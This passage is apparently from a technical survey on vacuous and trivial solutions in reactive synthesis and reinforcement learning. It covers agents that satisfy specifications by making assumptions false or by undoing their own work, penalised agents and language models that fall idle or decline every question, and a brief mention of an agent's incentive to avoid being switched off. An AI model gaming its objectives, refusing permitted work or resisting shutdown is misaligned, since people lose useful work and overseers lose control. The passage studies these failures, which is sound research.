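Without the third part, mutual exclusion, the arbiter could grant to both clients at every step. Mutual exclusion rules this out, but the arbiter can still alternate between client 1 and client 2 regardless of the requests. This takes two states, which is the minimum, because a one-state arbiter would have to grant always to both clients, always to the same one, or never to either. A synthesis tool that minimizes the number of states will therefore produce an arbiter that ignores the requests. This arbiter satisfies GF g₁ and GF g₂, so it is vacuous with respect to both requests.

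Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest replacing the first two parts with G(r₁ ↔ F g₁) and G(r₂ ↔ F g₂), so that a grant comes if and only if there is a request. No arbiter can satisfy this stronger specification, because the clients decide when to ask. If client 1 is silent at one step and makes a request at the next, it must receive no grant from the silent step on, yet must receive one at or after the request. A weaker addition to the original specification works: each client receives no grant before its first request and, after each grant, no other until it asks again. The alternating arbiter fails this requirement, but an arbiter that remembers unanswered requests and serves them in turn satisfies it.

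Designers can write such additions by hand only after they notice the problem. Non-vacuous synthesis instead makes the vacuity test part of the task. For each part of the formula, the synthesised system must have at least one execution where that part matters, meaning one that violates the corresponding stronger formula. For r₁, the stronger formula is GF g₁, so there must be some sequence of inputs for which client 1 eventually stops receiving grants for good. Linear temporal logic cannot express this requirement because its formulas apply to every execution, so the synthesis method must also handle requirements that a certain execution exists.

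The alternating arbiter fails this requirement, but another two-state arbiter passes. It keeps granting to one client until the other makes a request, then switches. If either client never makes a request, its grants can stop. But when neither client is requesting the resource, one still holds it. To remove such unnecessary grants, the method compares systems by the inputs that produce these revealing executions. One system is less vacuous than another if it has all the other's revealing inputs and at least one more. By repeatedly finding a less vacuous system, with up to four states allowed, the method reaches an arbiter that stops granting to each client once that client stops making requests.

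Researchers tested this method by deleting requirements from three published arbiter specifications and checking whether the method restored the missing behaviour. In all three cases, the synthesised system satisfied the full original specification after one to four rounds of improvement. However, the test suited the method, which favours systems whose grants stop. For one arbiter, the deleted requirements were the ones that forbade unnecessary grants. For another, the deletion allowed the arbiter to start a grant and never end it.

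Under some specifications, vacuity can be reduced indefinitely. Take (G r) → F g, which requires a grant at some point if the request stays on forever. A system can wait k steps, then grant if the request stayed on throughout and never grant otherwise. A system that waits k + 1 steps is less vacuous, because it also withholds the grant when the request lasts exactly k + 1 steps. Waiting one step longer always reduces vacuity, but waiting forever would break the specification, so no system in this chain is the least vacuous. If the grant is the useful work, reducing vacuity in this example makes the system do that work later and in fewer cases.

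Vacuity and triviality are therefore different. The vacuity test shows only that part of a formula had no effect on whether the system passed. The alternating arbiter wastes some turns but serves every client, and engineers sometimes choose such a fixed rotation because it is simple and fair. In the corridor, a robot that fetches from shelf A on a fixed timetable may satisfy "every waiting parcel is eventually collected" vacuously and still deliver all the parcels.

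### Making the assumption false

Few systems can do their job in every environment, so designers often state what they expect from it. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, study formulas of the form

(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF b₁ ∧ … ∧ GF bₙ),

where the left side lists assumptions about the environment and the right side lists what the system guarantees in return. The form is popular partly because synthesis from it is comparatively cheap. The number of basic steps grows with m × n × N², where N is the number of states in the design, whereas synthesis from arbitrary temporal formulas can take doubly exponential time.

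An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so a policy can satisfy this kind of specification by making the environment assumption false. Suppose staff in the corridor place a new parcel on shelf A only after the robot has taken the previous one. The designer writes (GF new parcel) → (GF delivery), meaning that the robot should keep making deliveries if new parcels keep arriving. Under the null policy, the robot never leaves its dock, so staff place at most one parcel on the shelf. The assumption that new parcels keep arriving is then false, and the formula holds even though the robot delivers nothing.

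*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises the owners a win provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. In the paper's formal example, the environment is assumed to send requests infinitely often and not to repeat a request before it receives a grant, and the system must answer each request at the next step. If the system never gives a grant, the environment cannot meet both assumptions.

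A system can also exploit an assumption that fails through no action of its own. Bloem and colleagues imagine flight control software designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. Once 100 planes arrive simultaneously, the specification is satisfied whatever happens next, so the software could stop serving every plane, including those it could easily handle.

Several fixes exist, and their paper finds fault with each. One changes the implication so that the system must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its safety assumptions. This works in the formal example, where the guarantee requires a grant "at the next step", because withholding the grant violates the guarantee before the environment has violated any assumption. If the guarantee only requires a grant *eventually*, no single step violates it, and the system can again satisfy the specification by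 doing nothing. The fix therefore fails for response and recurrence guarantees, including the delivery guarantee in the corridor.

Another approach is to check before synthesis that the environment can fulfil the assumptions whatever the system does. If it can, the system cannot make them false. A tool can test this by swapping the roles of system and environment and checking whether the environment could win. Bloem and colleagues call this condition rather strong. The corridor task is sensible but fails the check, because staff cannot keep supplying parcels to a robot that never collects them.

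A designer can instead rank the outcomes, giving 2 points if the system fulfils its guarantees, 1 if both the system and the environment fail, and 0 if only the system fails. This makes it worthwhile to serve the 101st plane. But synthesis methods usually maximise the score against the most hostile environment possible. If such an environment could prevent the system from earning 2 points, a system that earns only 1 ranks as high as any other, even if the real environment would have let it earn 2.

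The remaining proposals treat the environment as a partner. A tool could design both sides together so that all assumptions and guarantees hold, but then the system is only certain to work with that one environment. In assume-guarantee synthesis, the two sides must succeed together, and each must also keep its guarantees alongside any other partner that keeps its own. One side can then be replaced later, but the method can fail to find a solution even when two compatible designs exist. In one of the paper's examples, the first component must raise a signal infinitely often but never in two consecutive steps. The second must copy the signal one step later, and its output may never be off for two consecutive steps. Both specifications are met if the signal comes every second step. However, the first component can also meet its specification by raising the signal every third step, which makes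 the second component's specification impossible to meet. The paper sets out four goals (be correct, don't be lazy, never give up, cooperate), and none of the approaches it reviews meets them all.

Reinforcement learning offers a simpler way out, because the environment follows fixed probabilities and is not an opponent. The designer of the corridor can drop the assumption and write GF delivery. The robot must then also ensure a supply of parcels, so the null policy fails. Without the assumption, however, if staff stop supplying parcels one day, every policy has probability zero of satisfying GF delivery, and a policy that delivers the parcels already on the shelf scores no better than one that delivers nothing.

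### From formulas to rewards

Before most learning algorithms can use a formula, the designer has to turn it into rewards. The usual tool is an automaton, which changes state at each step according to which statements are true. For GF A ∧ GF B, its state can record which shelf the robot has to visit next. Some of its states or transitions are accepting, and the formula holds if the run passes through them infinitely often. The agent then learns in a combined environment whose states record both its position and the automaton's state, so its actions can depend on which visit is due.

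Sadigh and colleagues used Rabin automata, which define acceptance using pairs of good and bad state sets. A run is accepted if, for at least one pair, it visits the good states infinitely often and the bad states only finitely often. Their method picks one pair, gives a positive reward in its good states and a negative one in its bad states, and maximises the discounted return. The grid task needed only one pair and had 150 combined states, with rewards of 500 and −500 and γ = 0.98. They stated a theorem that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for some pair, every optimal policy also does, provided γ is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

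*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives counterexamples, including one in which an agent on a 2×2 grid must eventually stay forever in one of two safe cells and never enter a bad cell. From the starting cell, the action "go" takes it to one safe cell with probability p and to the other with probability 1 − p. The agent always succeeds if it goes once and then stays where it lands. But each pair in the automaton gives a reward for staying in only one of the two safe cells. An agent that lands in the other cell has a reason to leave, and it may then enter the bad cell. With p = 0.5, the best policy under either reward succeeds with probability only 2/3.

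Their other objection applies even to a single recurrence requirement. Compare a policy that always makes an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 probability of making them at every step forever and a 0.5 probability of never making any. The first policy always satisfies the formula, and the second does so with probability 0.5. If each accepting transition earns a reward of 1, the first averages 0.1 per step and the second averages 0.5. The second earns more because average reward depends on how often accepting transitions occur, while GF requires only that they keep occurring.

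Hahn and colleagues therefore changed what the learner maximises. They used a different kind of automaton, with no bad states, and added a final state t to the combined environment. Each accepting transition leads to t with a small probability 1 − ζ, and the agent maximises its probability of reaching t. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1. A run with only k reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k(1 − ζ), so it approaches 0 as ζ approaches 1. They proved that when ζ is close enough to 1, any policy that maximises the probability of reaching t also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

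How close ζ must be to 1 depends on the environment. In one test, the agent chose between two chains of 20 states. One chain had many accepting transitions but led to a dead end, while the other had none but led to a region where accepting transitions recurred forever. With 20 accepting transitions, the dead-end route reaches t with probability 0.88 when ζ = 0.9, 0.18 when ζ = 0.99 and 0.002 when ζ = 0.9999. In the experiment, a learner with a low ζ assigned the two routes equal value, and its mixed policy satisfied the formula only half the time.

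Discounting causes a similar difficulty. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for first reaching a target, a route that always arrives after 20 steps has a return of 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. A gamble that arrives after two steps with probability 0.5, and otherwise never arrives, has a higher expected return of 0.5 × 0.81 ≈ 0.41. A γ closer to 1 would favour the safe route, but a longer safe route would restore the problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Alur and colleagues that no translation from reachability into discounted rewards preserves optimal policies in general. However, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves that, under assumptions common in this literature, the policy with the highest discounted return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. It describes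 guarantees for continuous states and actions as an open problem.

Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm uses no rewards. It estimates the environment's transition probabilities in stages, tightening its error margins at each one. With probability 1, after some finite stage it outputs only policies with the highest possible chance of reaching the target. Many researchers instead accept an imperfect translation of the specification into rewards. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026), for example, used a fixed discount factor and gave agents 1 for visiting an accepting state and −1 for reaching a state from which the automaton could no longer accept.

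None of this work helps the designer who wrote GF D. A translation is faithful if every policy that maximises the return also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, and a parked robot satisfies GF D with probability 1. In the construction by Hahn and colleagues, the parked robot and a robot that delivers parcels and passes the dock every four steps both reach t with probability 1, so they are equally good.

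The common, less faithful translation uses discounted reward, which turns the tie between the two robots into a clear preference for parking. Suppose each step at the dock earns a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9. Starting from the dock, the parked robot's return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while the working robot's is 1/(1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 2.9.

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* states the general point as a theorem. If one formula implies another, a policy that is certain to satisfy the stronger formula is optimal for a learner rewarded for satisfying either one. For example, GF D ∧ GF delivery implies GF D, so the working robot is optimal under both. The parked robot is also optimal under GF D, so a reward for satisfaction alone does not separate the two. The paper's shaping rewards progress towards acceptance, but it does not separate them either, because it is potential-based and leaves the ranking of policies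 unchanged.

The choice between equally good policies then depends on details of training. The paper tested this in *FrozenLake*, a grid game where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. An extra clause required the agent to visit a reset square after stepping on an activation square. One eight-move route passed through both squares and another avoided the activation square, so both satisfied the formula and earned the same return. For each trained policy, the paper measured the share of successful runs in which the reset clause had no effect, and compared it with the share for other policies that performed equally well. Across 50 training runs per method, this share was on average 0.24 higher than for the comparison policies when the reward was given only at the end, and 0.17 lower with shaping. Shaping therefore made learners somewhat more likely to take the route that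 used the clause, even though it did not make that route any better.

A different formula had a much more reliable effect. In a further *FrozenLake* test, one formula required the agent to visit the activation square and another forbade it. Each formula was used in 50 training runs with a reward only at the end, and every run produced a policy that satisfied its formula.

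## Why do penalties and safety requirements teach agents not to act?

A safety requirement, G ¬p, only forbids p, whereas a recurrence requirement such as GF D at least requires the robot to go somewhere. Suppose the designer of the corridor robot writes that it must never hit anyone, never drop a parcel and never run its battery flat. A robot that stays at the dock meets all of these requirements, and it would still meet them if the designer added more prohibitions of the same kind. A prohibition excludes the null policy only if doing nothing would violate it. Penalties have the same effect. If an agent can only lose points, and standing still loses none, then it cannot do better than stand still, as with the corridor robot that was penalized only for moving.

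Doing nothing is sometimes unsafe. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably leads to a crash. Stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous too, because another car may run into it. In this setting, the requirement "never collide" excludes the null policy and forces the agent to steer, but it doesn't force the agent to go anywhere useful. A car that takes the next exit and parks satisfies the requirement from then on, so there is still a trivial solution, which takes only a few more steps. A prohibition forces an agent to keep acting only if the agent has no safe place to stop, and even then the agent only has to avoid the forbidden event.

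### The inaction trap

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, study agents built on language models and use the term "inaction trap" for when a penalized agent learns to avoid every penalty by not acting. In their motivating case, an agent phones a bank to settle a customer's billing dispute. It should not call outside business hours or skip the bank's identity checks. A reward for settling the dispute cannot teach these rules, since breaking them often makes a settlement more likely.

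The method adds penalties and credits for individual actions to the outcome reward. A fixed program checks each action against a list of rules. It subtracts λ if the action breaks a rule, for example by deleting files destructively, and adds β if the action fulfils an obligation, such as reading a file before changing it. The program assigns these amounts to the responsible action, not to the whole attempt, and the method scales them separately from the outcome reward so that neither dominates the other.

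The learning algorithm compares a group of the model's attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, often divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes the actions in attempts with positive advantages more likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, this happens when the whole group succeeds or when the whole group fails, which is common early in training on hard tasks. When a model was trained with the outcome reward alone on a set of file-handling tasks that it initially solved about 8% of the time, it learned nothing in 65% of training iterations.

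When every attempt fails, a penalty can still give the attempts different rewards. Suppose four failed attempts break 2, 1, 1 and 0 rules, with a penalty of 0.5 per violation. Their rewards are −1, −0.5, −0.5 and 0, the average is −0.5, and the advantages (without any rescaling) are −0.5, 0, 0 and +0.5. The model now has something to learn from, but training reinforces only the attempt without violations, and that may be the one in which the agent gave up at once.

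Li and Shi state the general point in terms of variance. If O is the outcome reward and Φ is the total of penalties and credits, weighted by w, then within a group

Var(O + wΦ) = Var(O) + w² Var(Φ) + 2w Cov(O, Φ).

When every attempt fails, O is constant, so Var(O) and the covariance are both zero, and the model learns only from Φ. If Φ contains only penalties, the easiest way to improve it is to act less.

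To isolate the trap, they trained a 30-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3 to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. They compared five reward signals, with three training runs for each:

| Reward signal | Result |
|---|---|
| Credit for any valid step | Kept proving theorems in all three runs |
| Credit for progress towards a proof | Kept proving theorems in all three runs |
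| Credit for progress, depending on the eventual outcome | Kept proving theorems in all three runs, most consistently |
| Penalty for invalid steps, plus a credit | Collapsed in two runs, reached a success rate of 1.0 in the other |
| Penalty for invalid steps alone | Fell to a success rate of essentially zero in all three runs |

Under the penalty alone, a flawless proof and an empty attempt both score zero, the maximum, but a model that still makes many mistakes can produce an empty attempt far more easily. Li and Shi give this explanation, though they report only success rates here, not how many steps the models tried. They also found the results noisy at this model size and rely only on which signals survived. The experiment shows that this penalty fails alone. It does not show that adding an outcome reward would have made it work, because none of the five signals combined just those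 two.

### Fewer violations at a low success rate

Li and Shi tested the combined method on TerminalBench, a benchmark in which agents solve tasks by issuing real shell commands. The penalty applied to destructive commands. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model five times with each reward:

| Average | Penalty and outcome reward | Outcome reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
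| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |
| Success rate | 0.097 | 0.122 |

The penalized agent broke far fewer rules and was clearly not idle. But both agents failed roughly nine tasks in ten, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the penalty reduces success. If the penalty had halved the success rate of 0.122, the drop of 0.061 would have been smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.076). The same penalty might reduce a stronger agent's success considerably or not at all. Li and Shi acknowledge this limit and describe a test on a highly capable model as an important next step.

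In simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained with the outcome reward alone solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. The full method kept success high and nearly eliminated violations, and agents took about as many actions as before. But the researchers designed the rules and the environment together, and the agent could always comply and still succeed.

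A high count of productive actions is also weak evidence of useful work. In a software-repair experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model made about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout when given the outcome reward alone. With penalties and credits added, the figure rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other, but the model fixed essentially no bugs under either reward. Li and Shi point out that part of this rise is built in, because the credits reward running tests and editing code. Penalized behaviour also fell, which the credits do not directly explain.

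### Four rules for penalties

Li and Shi draw four design rules from their experiments, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

One recommendation is to **penalize specific bad actions rather than a lack of progress**, because an agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps. No experiment tests this recommendation directly. The closest one used τ-bench, a benchmark where the agent handles airline customers' requests. General rules such as "confirm before calling" led to the inaction trap within a handful of training iterations, because an agent can avoid unconfirmed calls by making no risky calls. Yet these rules targeted specific actions, and an agent can also avoid destructive commands by issuing no commands, so following the recommendation does not by itself prevent the trap.

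**The outcome reward should remain the main reason to act.** The theorem-proving experiment supports this, with the gap already described. The outcome reward must also be large enough, given how often the agent can expect to succeed, to satisfy the earlier inequality for when moving is worthwhile.

**Pairing each penalty with a credit for the compliant action can help.** On the simulated tasks, versions of the method without the credits and without example demonstrations did not reliably produce agents that were both successful and compliant. When a separate test on the file-handling tasks removed only the credit, the model learned nothing from more training iterations and had a lower final success rate. In the theorem-proving experiment, though, adding a credit to the penalty rescued only one run in three.

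**The agent should be able to find the compliant action but not fake it.** Li and Shi tested whether an agent could find it, using a task in which the agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the write appeared to succeed but did nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its instructions included the rule. Reward could not reinforce an action that never occurred, so every method that relied on reward alone ended with zero success. One demonstration raised success on new instances to 100%.

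For the second half, Li and Shi replaced the rule-checking program with the model's own judgement of whether it had complied. This judge caught every violation, but about 6% of the violations it reported were false alarms. Models trained with it still averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task. With the fixed program, violations averaged 0.38 and success averaged 0.33. Li and Shi call the program decisive in every run, but the standard deviation of success was 0.47, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would produce.

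### Charging for impact

Rule lists require the designer to know the bad actions in advance. Impact penalties are an attempt to do without such lists by charging the agent for changing its surroundings, whatever the change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where r is the task reward, s′ is a baseline state and d measures how far the actual state departs from it. One such measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. An agent that breaks a vase can never again reach any state with the vase intact, so it pays for every one of them.

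The baseline decides what counts as the agent's doing:

| Baseline | The actual state is compared with… | Bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world when the agent began | Prevent changes that others cause |
| Inaction | the world now if the agent had never acted | Undo its own work |
| Stepwise inaction | the world now if the agent had skipped its last action | Leave harm in motion once it has paid for it |

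Under either inaction baseline, if an agent does nothing, the actual state matches the baseline state. The departure d is therefore zero at every step, and the null policy gets a perfect penalty score. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) lists this among the reasons for choosing the stepwise baseline, which "ensures that not acting incurs zero penalty".

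The starting-state baseline can penalize an idle agent, but only for changes that others cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a grid world where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with a relative-reachability penalty took the dish off the belt on its way to the goal. The inaction and stepwise inaction baselines both removed this incentive. In another grid world, the agent earned a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it reached the end and broke. With the inaction baseline and most versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. The stepwise baseline prevented this.

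The corridor shows how much depends on the baseline. Suppose there is one parcel, delivering it earns 5 once, moves are free and γ = 0.9. The penalty is β = 1 at each step where the number of parcels on shelf B differs from the baseline. Measured from the moment of delivery, the returns are:

| Baseline | Do nothing | Deliver and leave the parcel | Deliver, then take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0 | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
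| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 1 − 0.9 = 3.1 |

Under the inaction baseline, the robot receives a penalty for the delivered parcel at every later step, so its best policy is to deliver the parcel and then remove it. Under the stepwise baseline, it receives the penalty only once, so it leaves the parcel there. If the designer raises β to 6, doing nothing becomes the best policy under both baselines.

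Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight β between 0.1 and 300 in each experiment and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences. Their results therefore show that a good weight exists in these small worlds, but a designer without such a measure would still have to find it. The usual method is to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent acts. Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent may then go straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. In their example, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The plant stays shut when the weight is high, but at a lower weight the agent may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste, and no weight corrects that choice.

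Lindner and colleagues expect agents to have the strongest incentive to do nothing where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. Almost any action then leads to a world very different from the baseline, so the penalty applies to ordinary movement as well as to real damage. Better prediction makes this worse, because the agent foresees more of the differences. One suggestion, which they had not seen anyone implement, is to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, so that random disturbances average out.

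A zero penalty for inaction is harmful where inaction is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, which will crash at any moment if the driver does nothing. Since the crash would destroy the coffee in the car anyway, the stepwise baseline gives no penalty for spilling it. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives a more serious case. A car accelerates towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing, and will hit the pedestrian unless it brakes. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted death when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. From then on, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so driving on adds no further penalty and braking may add one.

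Proponents expect the task reward, not the penalty, to give the agent a reason to act. Vika argues that a task reward cannot list everything an agent should *not* do, but can reasonably be expected to capture what it *should* do. In the vase example, rewarding the agent for every step the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue, removes its incentive to put the vase back. The baseline only describes what happens by default. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise distinguishes a reference point for measuring impact from a standard for judging performance, so a perfect penalty score does not show whether the agent did its job.

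This answer is sound but incomplete, because it relies on the task reward to solve the problem. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make side effects worthwhile. Many tasks also lack a clear finished state, and an agent that earns reward for as long as the task stays finished has an incentive to avoid being switched off.

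Most of this evidence comes from toy environments. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says impact measures have limited reach partly because they require agents to observe the state of the world, which agents in open-ended settings cannot do fully. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a narrower penalty on language-model agents that could do one another favours at the expense of an absent team. Penalizing harmful favours reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% in cases designed to tempt the agents. The agents became safer partly by helping less, as the penalty also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5% and lowered the requesters' success by the same seven percentage points.

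### The freezing robot

A robot can also stop acting without having learned to stop. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot problem", which occurs when a planning program steers a robot through a crowd. Once the crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres.

A robot can freeze in a crowd when its planner forecasts each pedestrian's path separately. The planner becomes less certain with every step it looks ahead, until the places where someone might be cover all the available floor. Many researchers therefore worked on better forecasts, but *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that even perfect forecasts of this kind would not be enough. If the planner treats everyone's future path as fixed, the robot must fit into whatever space those paths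 leave free. As more people enter the same area, that space shrinks and the best available path gets worse. Three people walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, even though they would move apart for someone coming the other way.

The frozen robot therefore differs from the corridor robot parked at its dock. In its model, nobody makes room, so freezing is the best plan. Trautman notes that a safe path usually exists in a real crowd, so freezing is not the best policy there. Changing the reward would not correct the model, and a larger penalty for standing still could make the robot run into people.

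Trautman's solution is to predict the paths of the robot and the pedestrians together. His method, interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a probability distribution over smooth paths for each person and for the robot, then gives more weight to combinations of paths in which they avoid one another. The robot follows its own part of the most probable combination. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that people will give way to whatever the robot does, because it would produce an aggressive and possibly dangerous robot. In his model, if someone keeps walking straight ahead, the observations eventually outweigh the expectation of cooperation and the robot goes around them.

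He tested the method in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, in 488 runs with several planners. At close to one person per square metre, the version that also modelled people's possible destinations performed about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Excessive caution could also be dangerous. In one run, the robot swerved so far to avoid the crowd that it hit a wall.

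Some later methods reduce freezing without modelling cooperation. *Frozone* (2020) identifies areas where the robot is likely to get stuck and steers it away from them, but cannot prevent freezing altogether unless people cooperate. *HiCrowd* (2026) has the robot follow a group of people heading in a suitable direction. According to the survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), robots trained by reinforcement learning also often stop or become overcautious when most nearby actions look risky.

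The collision penalty may be causing these robots to freeze. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) warn in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* that large collision penalties can encourage freezing. They added potential-based shaping that rewards progress towards the goal and penalises coming too close to people. This proximity penalty is smaller per person in denser crowds so that it does not outweigh the incentive to move. They trained their robot in a simulated arena of nine square metres with 11 to 16 pedestrians. In tests with up to 21 pedestrians, it stood still less than 1% of the time.

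With 21 pedestrians, the shaped robot reached the goal without a collision in 86.4% of episodes. A standard geometric planner did so in 74.8%, and froze more often as the crowd grew, even though it was given everyone's exact position and speed. But a robot trained with the collision penalty and no shaping succeeded in 79.6% of episodes, and in about 95% in the lighter crowds. The penalty had therefore not taught it inaction, and most of the shaping's benefit appeared only in crowds denser than those in training. The shaped robot also reached its goal in at least 98% of all episodes, so in roughly one in eight episodes with the densest crowd, it had a collision but still reached the goal.

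Such results can be hard to carry over to real crowds because the pedestrians are simulated. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) describes the CrowdNav++ simulator, in which people avoid one another but do not react to the robot. This stops a robot from scoring well by driving into the crowd and relying on people to move aside. It also removes the cooperation that Trautman considers essential in dense crowds, so a robot that waits in the simulator may be responding correctly to people who will not make room.

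## Why do language models trained with penalties stop answering?

When developers penalize wrong answers to stop a language model from making things up, training can lead the model to decline every question. This is a trivial solution, since a model that never answers is never wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue for such penalties in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They blame this partly on tests that award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so that a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose subtracting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question.

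### When is an answer worth giving?

Under the proposed rule, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −λ and an abstention earns 0. If the model is right with probability q, answering earns on average

m = q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ,

which is positive only when q > λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 4.5, the threshold is 4.5/5.5 ≈ 0.82. Answering a question that the model gets right 70% of the time then scores −0.65 on average, and answering one that it gets right 90% of the time scores +0.45. Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold t and set the penalty to t/(1 − t), which is 1 for t = 0.5 and 9 for t = 0.9. (For t = 0.75 they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

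The best policy answers the questions above the threshold and declines the rest. If any question clears the threshold, declining every question is therefore not strictly a trivial policy, but it can come close. Suppose λ = 4.5 and the model has a 25% chance of being right on four questions in five and a 95% chance on the fifth. Answering scores −3.125 on average on the hard questions and +0.725 on the easy ones.

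| Policy | Average score per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −2.355 |
| Answer nothing | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | +0.145 |

A model that starts by answering everything gains 2.355 points by falling silent, and only another 0.145 by learning which questions to answer.

### How the model falls silent

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can leave a model stuck near the middle row of this table. Training adjusts the model in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the expected reward (the reward gradient), rather than jumping to the best policy. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the base model it started from. This penalty pulls the model back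 towards the base model.

Suppose the model answers a question with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where training adjusts the number v and the base model had the value v₀. The combined push on v is

p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The m comes from the reward, and the β term comes from the anchor. The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both, and it falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. Both terms therefore approach zero as the model stops answering.

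The reward gradient fades because a model that almost never answers produces few answers to score. The KL penalty's pull toward the base model also fades, because the penalty stays small even when the model never answers. For a base model that answers 88% of questions, the divergence at total silence is ln(1/0.12) ≈ 2.1, so with β = 0.001 the penalty is about 0.002 points. The divergence in the opposite direction would grow without limit as the probability of answering, p, approached zero, which would keep the model answering some questions, but standard training does not use that direction.

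Fading forces alone would not make a model stop answering questions it can answer. If every question had its own v and β were small, training would raise v for the easy questions and lower it for the hard ones. Che and colleagues identify three conditions for the collapse and find that removing any one of them prevents it in the cases they analyse.

A model stops answering only if answering everything loses points on average, as it does in the table. In the simulations, average accuracy was 0.55, and the model stopped answering at λ = 4.5 but not at λ = 1, where the threshold is only 0.5.

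The questions must also share a bounded readout of the model's confidence. Che and colleagues write v = a + bφ, where φ is a confidence signal between 0 and 1 that varies by question, while a and b are the same for all questions. In the example, there are more hard questions than easy ones, and each hard question pushes a down harder than an easy one pushes it up. So a falls, which lowers v for the easy questions too. Only b can separate the two kinds, and because φ stays between 0 and 1, the gap in v between two questions can't exceed the size of b. During the collapse, b grows only with the logarithm of training time, so any recovery comes very late.

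Finally, the model must be able to abstain during training. An abstention earns 0 whether or not the model knew the answer, so it provides no evidence about which questions are worth answering.

An engineer who watched only the average reward would probably mistake this failure for successful training. If p is small and equal for all questions, v falls at a rate of |m|p, where m is now the average over questions, and p falls at a rate of |m|p². After training time t, p is about 1/(|m|t), and the average reward, −|m|p, is about −1/t. Che and colleagues prove that the reward also follows this curve for the shared readout, up to logarithmic factors. In the example, the average reward is −2.07 when the model answers 88% of all questions and −0.02 when it answers 1%. The curve rises steeply and then levels off, much as it would if the model were learning to avoid mistakes. A model that had learned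 to choose its questions would score above zero, so a curve that flattens just below zero is a warning. Plotting the share of questions answered would show the problem directly.

### How group normalization moves the threshold

Group normalization means dividing each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. Suppose that in a group of G attempts at the same question, one gives an answer with reward r and the others abstain. The average is r/G and the standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G, so the advantage of the answer is

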